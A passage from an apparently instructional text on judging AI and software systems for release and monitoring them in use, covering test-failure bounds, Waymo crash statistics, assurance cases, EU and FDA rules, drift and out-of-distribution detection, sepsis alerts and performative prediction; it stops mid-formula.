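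Other reasons for having a person decide have nothing to do with accuracy. Green cites research suggesting that people find decisions by algorithms less fair than decisions by people, and that being evaluated by an algorithm can feel dehumanising. People may also need somebody who can explain a decision and reconsider it. Error rates don't measure how much these reasons matter, but a test can show whether the person is really making the decision. If an official approves nearly every seeded error within seconds, the agency has automated the decision, even if its policy says a person makes it.

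## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for release

Whoever decides whether to release a system usually has to judge uneven evidence: good results on held-out records, a few failures found by a search, perhaps a proof about one component, and a test of the people who will supervise the system. A test in which nothing went wrong is the easiest case to reason about, but even that proves less than most people expect.

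### What a clean test proves

The 3/n rule for random tests follows from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the formula 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 cases with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If only 90 of those cases involved children, the bound for children is 3.3%. A tester needs 3,000 cases with no failures from each of ten groups, or 30,000 in all, to get the bound down to 0.1% for every group.

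What counts as a case depends on the failure being tested. A system can miss sepsis only in a patient who has it, so at a hospital like Michigan, where 7% of stays involved sepsis, collecting 3,000 cases would take about 43,000 stays.

One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. Developers may be tempted to fix the fault and rerun the test until a version passes without failures. Suppose ten successive versions all have a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Each has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-case test, so the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Whoever judges the evidence therefore needs to know about the failed attempts.

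The test can also reject good systems. A system that fails in 0.03% of cases has less than a third of the failure rate that a 0.1% target allows, but it has only a 41% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure.

### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

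Real fleets will have some crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a company must drive to measure the rate to within 20%, and how far it must drive to show that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers. For the last question they required 80% power, meaning that a fleet that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing the test.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
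|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without the normal distribution, and it hardly affects the 11 billion, over which they would expect about 99 deaths. But it matters for cars that are much safer than human drivers. For an 80% improvement, their formula gives about 177 million miles, which is too low because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles with at most two deaths. A company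 with very safe cars can show that they are safer than human drivers in far fewer than 11 billion miles, though still not before release.

### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes and reports that the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Two of the three happened in the area and period covered by the 271.3 million miles. In San Francisco, a collision of at least five vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, killed one person. *Data*, a 2026 article on tucson.com, reports that a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a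 Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit the rider.

Two deaths in Waymo's 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.7, so the real rate could be anywhere from about a tenth of the human rate to more than twice it. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a less favourable calculation by Matthew Raifman, who studies traffic safety at Berkeley. At 127 million miles, two fatal crashes gave Waymo a higher death rate than American drivers, who average one death per 80 million miles. Waymo's total mileage has since more than doubled, and the same calculation now gives one death per 136 million miles, better than the national average. Either result could easily be due to chance. The calculation is also biased against Waymo,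 because it attributes the whole San Francisco death to one of at least five vehicles involved, whereas the national rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles.

Injuries are common enough for a real comparison. On Waymo's figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death (about 3 instead of 58). Three of its areas had no serious crashes, and the 3/n rule shows how much each of these results is worth:

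| Area | Miles driven | Human rate of serious crashes per million miles | 95% upper bound for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Waymo reports a 100% reduction for all three. In Los Angeles, even the upper bound on Waymo's rate is less than a third of the human rate, but in Atlanta, Waymo's true rate could still be higher than the human rate.

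*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, reached a similar conclusion about crashes in general. Companies report tiny scrapes that a human driver would never mention, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from several companies and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but the human rate would predict only 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

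Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor whom Zipper interviewed, objects to such comparisons because about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers, so there are fewer people in the car to injure. But Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, and its own airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Another objection is that Waymo drives on slower roads. Both comparisons exclude freeways from the human data, but Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for speed limits on other roads. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, so slower streets may explain part of the difference.

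Waymo's comparison covers only crashes on surface streets in which something touches its car. It therefore leaves out a crash described in Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, in which an SUV driver tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The contact rule is fair because police statistics also leave out drivers whose vehicles were not touched, but a car that provokes crashes among other drivers could still look safe under it.

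The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. This probably exaggerates the improvement, because in June 2025 the federal government raised the damage threshold above which companies must report a crash. Some of the minor crashes in the 2023 figure would no longer be counted.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average human driver on the same streets, but that average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and an attentive driver would be harder to beat. The evidence cannot be extended to other companies. They are required to report their crashes but not their mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

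### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft designers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure of a critical system in a billion flight hours. Under the 3/n rule, a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure to show this, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical test can establish such a figure before use, even if several programs are combined. Suppose two teams write separate programs, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both programs will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testers could confirm each program's own rate in four months with 100 copies. But the only direct way to check that the failures are independent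 is to count joint failures, which takes as long as the original test. A 1986 experiment also gives good reason to doubt independence. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and found many more joint failures than independence would predict, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to the same conclusion by asking what a clean record implies about the future. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours is about

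t / (t + s)

After a system has run for a year without failure, it has about a 50% chance of running a second year without failure, and about a 1 in 114,000 chance of running a billion hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether careful development, experience with similar systems and formal proofs could close this gap. They found that such evidence helps, but by far less than the factor required.

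This is a reason to design systems so that safety does not depend on nearly perfect software. If a simple mechanical valve limits an infusion pump's flow rate, the pump can tolerate a far less reliable dosing program, and engineers can inspect and test the valve much more thoroughly than a neural network.

### When 3/n is the wrong bound

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If 3,000 test images come from 300 patients and all ten images of a patient succeed or fail together, the tester has only 300 independent trials and a bound of 1%. Cars that run the same software share its flaws, so one unusual event can affect many of them at once. Zipper reports that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos froze in place and blocked major intersections when the traffic lights went dark.

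The test conditions also have to match those of actual use. Waymo says that none of the cities in its comparison gets appreciable snow, so its 271.3 million miles provide no direct evidence about driving in snow. The 2026 tucson.com article reports that the company paused its freeway service in May because of problems around construction sites. Good results on city streets had not shown whether the cars could handle these sites.

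Finally, the system must stay the same. Waymo updates its software often, and its crash figures combine all versions. Koopman thinks companies should start counting again after every major update, since nobody knows in advance whether the new version is worse. Waymo replies that it tests each major update before release. It adds that researchers who study safety technology routinely group different versions, because smaller samples have less statistical power.

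Both sides have a point, and how much a restart sets back the evidence depends on the type of crash. Suppose a version drives 50 million miles before the next major update. At the rates Waymo reports, it would have about 34 crashes with injuries, against 188 for human drivers, which is plenty to compare. But 50 million miles without a death would only rule out death rates above 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. A company can therefore check injuries version by version, but it will probably never have a useful death rate for a single version. Koopman estimates that even the combined record of all versions needs about 2 billion miles to provide one.

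### Evidence from outside the test

A sensible hospital judges a product by more than its latest test. It may know that an earlier version worked well, that similar hospitals are satisfied, or that a developer has proved a property of one component. Bayesian statistics can combine such prior evidence with new results.

Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a system has a flaw that makes it fail in 1% of cases, and a 90% chance that it has no flaw. A flawed system would get through 100 cases without a failure 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). After 100 clean cases, the probability of the flaw is

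(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9) ≈ 4%

If the experts had started at 50%, the same test would have left them at 27%. With little test data, the final figure depends mostly on the starting belief, so a reviewer should ask where that belief came from. It often comes from the supplier's own results. The Michigan study showed that a hospital relying on Epic's published figures for Epic's first sepsis score would have started out far too optimistic.

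The calculation also assumes that the test could have revealed the flaw. If the flaw appears only in children and the test included none, a clean result leaves the probability at 10%, no matter how many adults the testers add.

Waymo uses prior evidence to argue that its cars will prevent deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it took the role of the driver who had started it, and 82% when it took the role of the other driver. This supports the inference from fewer injuries to fewer deaths, but human drivers had caused all of the crashes, and software can also fail in ways that people don't. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a driverless car run by Cruise. The car then dragged her another 20 feet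 as it drove to the kerb. A simulation based on people's fatal mistakes would be unlikely to include such a failure.

### Writing an assurance case

Because the evidence comes in many forms, someone has to explain how it all supports a conclusion. An assurance case is a written explanation that contains a claim about a system in a stated use, an argument that divides the claim into smaller ones, evidence for each, and the doubts that remain. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Waymo prepares one before releasing a version of its software. The top claim is that there is no unreasonable risk. To support it, Waymo groups the possible hazards and sets acceptance criteria for them. It later uses its crash statistics to check whether this process works.

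Suppose a hospital wants to introduce a sepsis alert. The hospital's top claim is that patients with sepsis on adult wards will get treatment earlier, without delays for other patients.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The score flags sepsis before staff suspect it | It flagged 240 of 400 cases in a silent test at this hospital, counting only scores from before anyone acted | Only 20 of the 400 patients were under 34 |
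| Nurses examine flagged patients within 15 minutes | They did so for 27 of 30 test alerts | All 30 alerts came on weekdays |
| An earlier examination leads to earlier treatment | Doctors at the hospital expect it to | Nobody has measured it |
| The extra examinations do not delay other care | Managers estimate that each nurse has time for two more per shift | The estimate assumes a fully staffed ward |

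The argument is that patients benefit if the score flags them early, nurses respond, doctors treat sooner and nobody else has to wait. The third of these claims, that doctors treat sooner, is the weakest. The silent test cannot support it, because nobody saw the alerts. Of 100 patients with sepsis, the score should flag 60, and nurses should examine 54 of those in time. If doctors would have treated 44 of the 54 just as early without an alert, only 10 patients benefit. Without the third row, the case would show two good percentages and look complete.

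The hospital can address a doubt by collecting more evidence or by claiming less. It could introduce the alert on a few wards first and compare treatment times with wards that do not have it yet. It could exclude patients under 34 until it has tested more of them, and it could repeat the nurses' test at night and on weekends.

Small doubts also add up. If the hospital is 95% sure of each of four supporting claims and needs all of them, its confidence in the top claim may be as low as 80%. These percentages are judgments that nobody can reliably measure, but the calculation shows why a long argument can be doubtful even when every step seems nearly certain.

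### Do such cases only confirm what their authors believe?

Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that assurance cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather have them look for ways it could be dangerous, as they would in a hazard analysis.

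The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed serious dangers that a careful one would have caught. The people who wrote it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork and hardly looked at the evidence.

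Defenders of assurance cases reply that the method can include a search for counterevidence. In Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, authors must look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be false, and record each one and how they answered it. The doubts column in the sepsis case is a simple version of this record, and a hospital can strengthen it by having someone who gains nothing from the release look for the doubts and fill it in.

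This reply is reasonable, but it depends on people who want to find problems and have the authority to delay a release. A supplier can leave out the column for doubts or fill it with harmless ones. There is little experimental evidence on whether assurance cases of any kind lead to better decisions. Their most dependable benefit is that outsiders can see which claims lack evidence, if the hospital lets them read the case.

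### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act requires some of this work for high-risk systems. These include systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI in certain products that already need outside safety certification, including many medical devices. A sepsis alert would normally belong to the second group.

Three of the duties directly affect the decision to release. Under Article 9, the provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a threshold to fit the results.

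Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch, so a provider could formally comply without running a test like the seeded-error test.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how accuracy was measured. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, since the right figure for a sepsis alert would not suit a system that ranks job applicants.

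These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed purposes and August 2027 for products. Shortly before the first date, the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Systems already on the market by then generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, so a European hospital with an older sepsis score will have to get the supplier's thresholds and accuracy figures through its contract.

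## Monitoring the system in use

An assurance case describes a system and its surroundings at the time of release. After that, hospitals admit different patients, laboratories replace tests, and software updates change how records store the results. The operator has to notice when these changes make the evidence in the assurance case unreliable, but the most informative signal is usually the last to arrive.

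### Four signals

| Signal | Example for a sepsis score | When it arrives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients without a lactate result | At once | Whether the scores have got worse |
| Outputs | Share of patients with an alert | At once | Whether more patients are ill or the score is wrong more often |
| Disagreement with users | Nurses dismiss alerts or complain about them | Minutes to weeks | Who is right |
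| Confirmed outcomes | Which patients turned out to have sepsis | Days to weeks | Why the results changed |

Outcomes can take much longer in other fields. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of card fraud, which a bank may confirm only when a customer disputes a payment, and loan default, which happens months after the lending decision. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and counts a default if it happens within a year. If a fault enters its model in January, the lender will make about 12,000 more loans before January's results are complete. Early defaults give some warning, but borrowers who default in the second month may differ from those who default in the tenth.

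### Three kinds of change

Let P(x) be how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y | x) the probability of outcome y given input x.

An input change alters P(x) but not P(y | x). If a city hospital takes over rural clinics, it will see different patients, but a patient with a given record may be as likely to develop sepsis as before.

The relation between a model's inputs x and the outcome y, written P(y | x), can change while the system is in use. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) reports that at five Massachusetts hospitals, 33.4% of patients with sepsis from COVID-19 died in the spring of 2020, compared with 14.9% in late 2022. Mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5%. A model trained on the early COVID-19 patients would have greatly overestimated the later patients' risk of death.

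A new way of recording data can change the data even if the patients stay the same. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when the hospital switched its data software from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Recorded outcomes can change in the same way. After the US government introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately.

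These changes can look alike in the data. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. If recorded listening falls, customers may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or the software may have failed to match some customers with their listening records and entered zeros. The service may need to retrain its model in the first case, but in the second it should repair the data.

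### A drift test

A drift test compares recent data with older data and does not require outcome data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within two weeks. The study used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals.

1. The tester chooses a reference set from a period when the model worked well, and a window of recent records. Subasri and colleagues used 14 days because the average patient stayed almost that long.
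2. A program runs both sets through a trained classifier and keeps only its outputs, which are easier to compare than the model's 91 inputs.
3. The program measures the distance between the two sets of outputs. Subasri and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy, which rates how similar each pair of outputs is and then calculates (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the recent set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets). The result is close to 0 if nothing has changed.
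4. To find out how large a distance chance could produce, the program shuffles the records between the two sets many times and recalculates. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, it reports a shift.
5. The program moves the window forward by a day and repeats the test.

If nothing changes, a daily test at the 5% significance level will still give about 18 false alarms a year. The result also depends on the number of records. The Toronto patients' average age was 67.8, with a standard deviation of 19.6 years. With 100,000 patients in each set, a difference of 0.2 years in average age would be statistically significant in a simple test, although it hardly matters in practice. With 100 patients in each set, the same test could miss a difference of five years.

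### Harmless shifts and invisible harm

A large shift in the input data can be harmless. Suppose a sepsis score misses 10% of cases at every age, and the hospital opens a ward for young adults. The drift test will detect the change in patients' ages, but the score will still miss 10% of cases.

The opposite case, in which P(y | x) changes but P(x) does not, is more dangerous. The inputs look the same as before, and so do the outputs, because a fixed model calculates them from the inputs alone. No test that uses only inputs and outputs can detect such a change. The operator has to learn about it from outcomes or from people who see the patients.

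### Does drift predict a loss of accuracy?

The Toronto study gives some support to drift tests. When one hospital changed how often it ordered BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots), the drift test detected both changes. The model's AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. When two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, the drift test found no shift. A comparison of the whole pandemic period with earlier data also found no shift, but the 14-day window showed one in April 2020. The researchers checked accuracy in many groups of patients, so the largest drops may partly reflect chance.

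In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) also found that changes in the data matched changes in accuracy. They trained a separate model on each year of a Boston hospital's records from 2008 to 2019 and tested it on every other year. The years fell into two groups, before and after the hospital adopted a new system of diagnosis codes. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the match comes mainly from one large change that the hospital knew about in advance.

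Leest and colleagues are more sceptical. They cite earlier research in which drift measures correlated only weakly with real drops in performance, and they show why in a simulation of the streaming service. They estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cancellations it catches with the share of its warnings that are right. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

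| What really changed | Assuming nothing changed | Assuming customers changed | Assuming recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the listening records became zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

An operator who guesses the wrong cause does worse than one who ignores the shift. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both kinds of change on old data with known outcomes and measuring the effect. In tests on real data with simulated faults, this generally improved the estimates. But it requires logs that show which part of the data processing failed, and it can't reproduce a change in P(y | x) that nobody has observed yet.

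Other researchers try to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method that checks whether models that fit the training data equally well increasingly disagree on new data. The method provably detects deterioration, but only under certain assumptions about the shift. If all the models rely on the same outdated relationship, they can agree and all be wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that tracks a model's average error over time and raises an alarm when it exceeds its original level by too much. This method limits the probability of a false alarm and is also designed to shorten the time until a correct one.

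### Detecting a single unfamiliar input

A drift test examines many records together, so it won't stop the software from scoring one photograph of the wrong thing. Detectors for single inputs, usually called out-of-distribution detectors, mostly use the classifier itself, and the simplest kind uses the classifier's confidence.

1. The classifier assigns a probability to each of its labels, such as 90% cat and 10% dog.
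2. The detector takes the highest probability as its measure of familiarity.
3. The tester sets a threshold that 95% of familiar images pass.
4. In use, the detector flags every image below the threshold.

Another kind of detector uses the numbers that the network calculates just before it chooses a label. For each label, the detector averages these numbers over the training images with that label. It flags a new image if the image's numbers are too far from all of the averages.

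*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither measure shows whether an input is unfamiliar. Low confidence means that no label scores clearly above the others. A network trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane a dog if the airplane has some feature that separates dogs from cats. In tests of 14 image classifiers, confidence-based detectors missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. The classifiers also often gave low confidence to photographs of several familiar objects, even though they had been trained on similar photographs.

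Distance-based detectors have a related weakness. The researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats. Larger networks did better, but even the largest tested could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

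Developers can add an "anything else" label, but it works only for things similar to the examples they supply. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else" classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did not do so for hamsters and mice. Training a network to give low confidence on unusual images also reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than 10%.

The criticism is convincing for objects the classifier has never learned, but an operator mainly wants to know when an answer is likely to be wrong. Low confidence can still help with that. If a network gives "cat" and "dog" similar scores, its answer is worth checking. Some unfamiliar inputs don't need a detector, because the abstention rules in the specification already catch them.

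### When most alarms are false

Bad inputs can be much rarer than sepsis, so even a good detector may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are bad. A detector with 95% sensitivity flags 95 of them. With 95% specificity, it also flags 5% of the 99,900 good inputs, or 4,995. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

The sepsis score in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* had a sensitivity of only 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. Even so, 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, because sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays, 33 times the rate of bad inputs in the example.

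The operator can set a stricter threshold. If this raises specificity to 99.9% but lowers sensitivity to 60%, the detector gives 60 true alarms and about 100 false ones. More than a third of its alarms are now true, but it misses 40 bad inputs instead of 5.

A second check can preserve more of the sensitivity. If the software sends all 5,090 original alarms to another detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about 86 true alarms and 250 false ones remain, so about a quarter are real. This assumes the two detectors make independent errors. If glare triggers false alarms in both, the second removes far fewer of them.

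If staff cannot check every alarm, they can review a random sample. Among 200 of the original alarms, they should find about four bad inputs. Finding 15 would suggest that something has changed. Sampling can warn staff of such a change, but it leaves most individual errors uncorrected.

Reviewers should also label a random sample of all inputs, whether or not the detector flagged them. If they label 200 a day and the classifier is wrong on 5%, after a month they will know its error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. This works for photographs, which a person can label immediately, but not for new loans, because no one knows yet whether they will be repaid.

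### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

A change in outputs can be hard to interpret, as the start of the pandemic shows. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis score at hospitals in four health systems. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week starting, in days after the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
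|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, the number of patients fell by 35% but the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the absence of healthier patients cannot explain the whole rise. Even if none of them would have caused an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The rest must have come from sicker new patients, a score that no longer worked properly, or both.

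The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and say they arose because the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of the researchers chaired the hospital committee that decided to pause the alerts. The explanation is plausible, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the score's accuracy, so their figures can't confirm it.

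The pause was reasonable even without this measurement. Wong and colleagues point out that accurate alerts can also be disruptive when staff have little time, and that hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. A monitor might have prompted the committee somewhat earlier. The share of patients with an alert had stayed at 9% or 10% for nine weeks, so a limit of 12% would have triggered an alarm in the week that began on day 14. But these are averages over 24 hospitals, and the change varied more among the smaller ones.

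### A minimal monitoring plan

Finlayson and colleagues recommend both a committee that watches for changes in technology, patients and behaviour and an easy way for clinicians to report problems. The following plan applies these recommendations to a hospital whose sepsis score normally flags 9% of patients and caught 60% of sepsis cases in its release test. The thresholds are examples that a hospital would have to adapt.

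| Signal | Owner | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned changes to tests, codes or software | IT manager | Any change that affects an input | Before the change, score the same records in the old and new form and compare |
| Inputs | Data engineer | The share of missing values for any input doubles within a week | Look for a recording fault, then ask the wards what has changed |
| Outputs | Doctor responsible for the score | More than 12% of patients flagged on three days in a row | Review 30 alerts the same day and inform the committee |
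| Disagreement with users | Senior nurse | Three complaints about alerts in a week | Review the patients concerned and reply to the staff who complained |
| Confirmed outcomes | Statistician | Fewer than 50 of the last 100 sepsis cases flagged before treatment | The committee decides within two days whether to repair, restrict or suspend the score |

The last threshold uses 100 cases because the share caught varies too much in smaller samples. If the score still catches 60% of cases overall, it will flag fewer than half about 2% of the time in a sample of 100 and about 10% of the time in a sample of 30. So a hospital with 30 cases a month needs more than three months to get a fairly reliable answer, and has to depend on the faster signals until then. Even that answer can be misleading if the alerts have changed which patients get a diagnosis of sepsis.

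The statistician should repeat the count for each age group and major illness, since the losses in Toronto varied widely between groups of patients. Somebody should also test the monitoring itself, for example by feeding it a copy of last week's data with the temperatures in the wrong unit and checking that the responsible person gets an alarm.

### What the FDA expects

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI products that count as medical devices. Manufacturers must already report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but a gradual loss of accuracy may never appear in these reports. The FDA addressed this problem in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the draft advises that manufacturers "in general" should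 have a plan to identify and respond to performance changes after a product is on the market. Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* explains that manufacturers may include the plan in their application to support the agency's review of risk controls.

The recommendations are not binding, and the FDA has marked the draft "Not for implementation". On 2 October 2026, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the draft was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months.

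The FDA has also asked for public comment on monitoring. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), open until December 2025, asked which measures companies and hospitals use, what triggers a closer investigation, and how they respond when performance declines. The request states that it does not set out regulatory expectations. In August 2026, the FDA again asked about monitoring after release, in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

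Meanwhile, more software may avoid the agency's review. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026) expects this to result from guidance issued in January 2026, although the FDA's commissioner also stressed monitoring after release. Guidance for AI devices will not cover products that don't count as devices, so a hospital that wants the supplier to monitor such a product should require this in the contract. Otherwise, the hospital would have to monitor the product itself, but the American Hospital Association told the FDA that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI systems, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

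## Measuring how predictions change what they predict

Monitoring compares a system's predictions with what happened afterwards. But people act on predictions, which can change the outcome. An operator who wants to know whether a system helped therefore has to estimate what would have happened without it.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate. This prediction is self-fulfilling because the high rate makes the loan harder to repay. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a more serious case, in which a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. A prediction can also be self-defeating. If a model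 predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, the staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home, as the hospital intended, and the prediction turns out wrong.

Neither effect requires the system to optimize for it. The bank's model can affect outcomes even if it is a fixed formula with no information about interest rates, because the bank uses its predictions to set those rates. A system can therefore pass every test for hidden incentives and still change the outcomes it predicts.

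### What retraining settles on

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest error on a fixed set of data. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that arise when people use a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on these data:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

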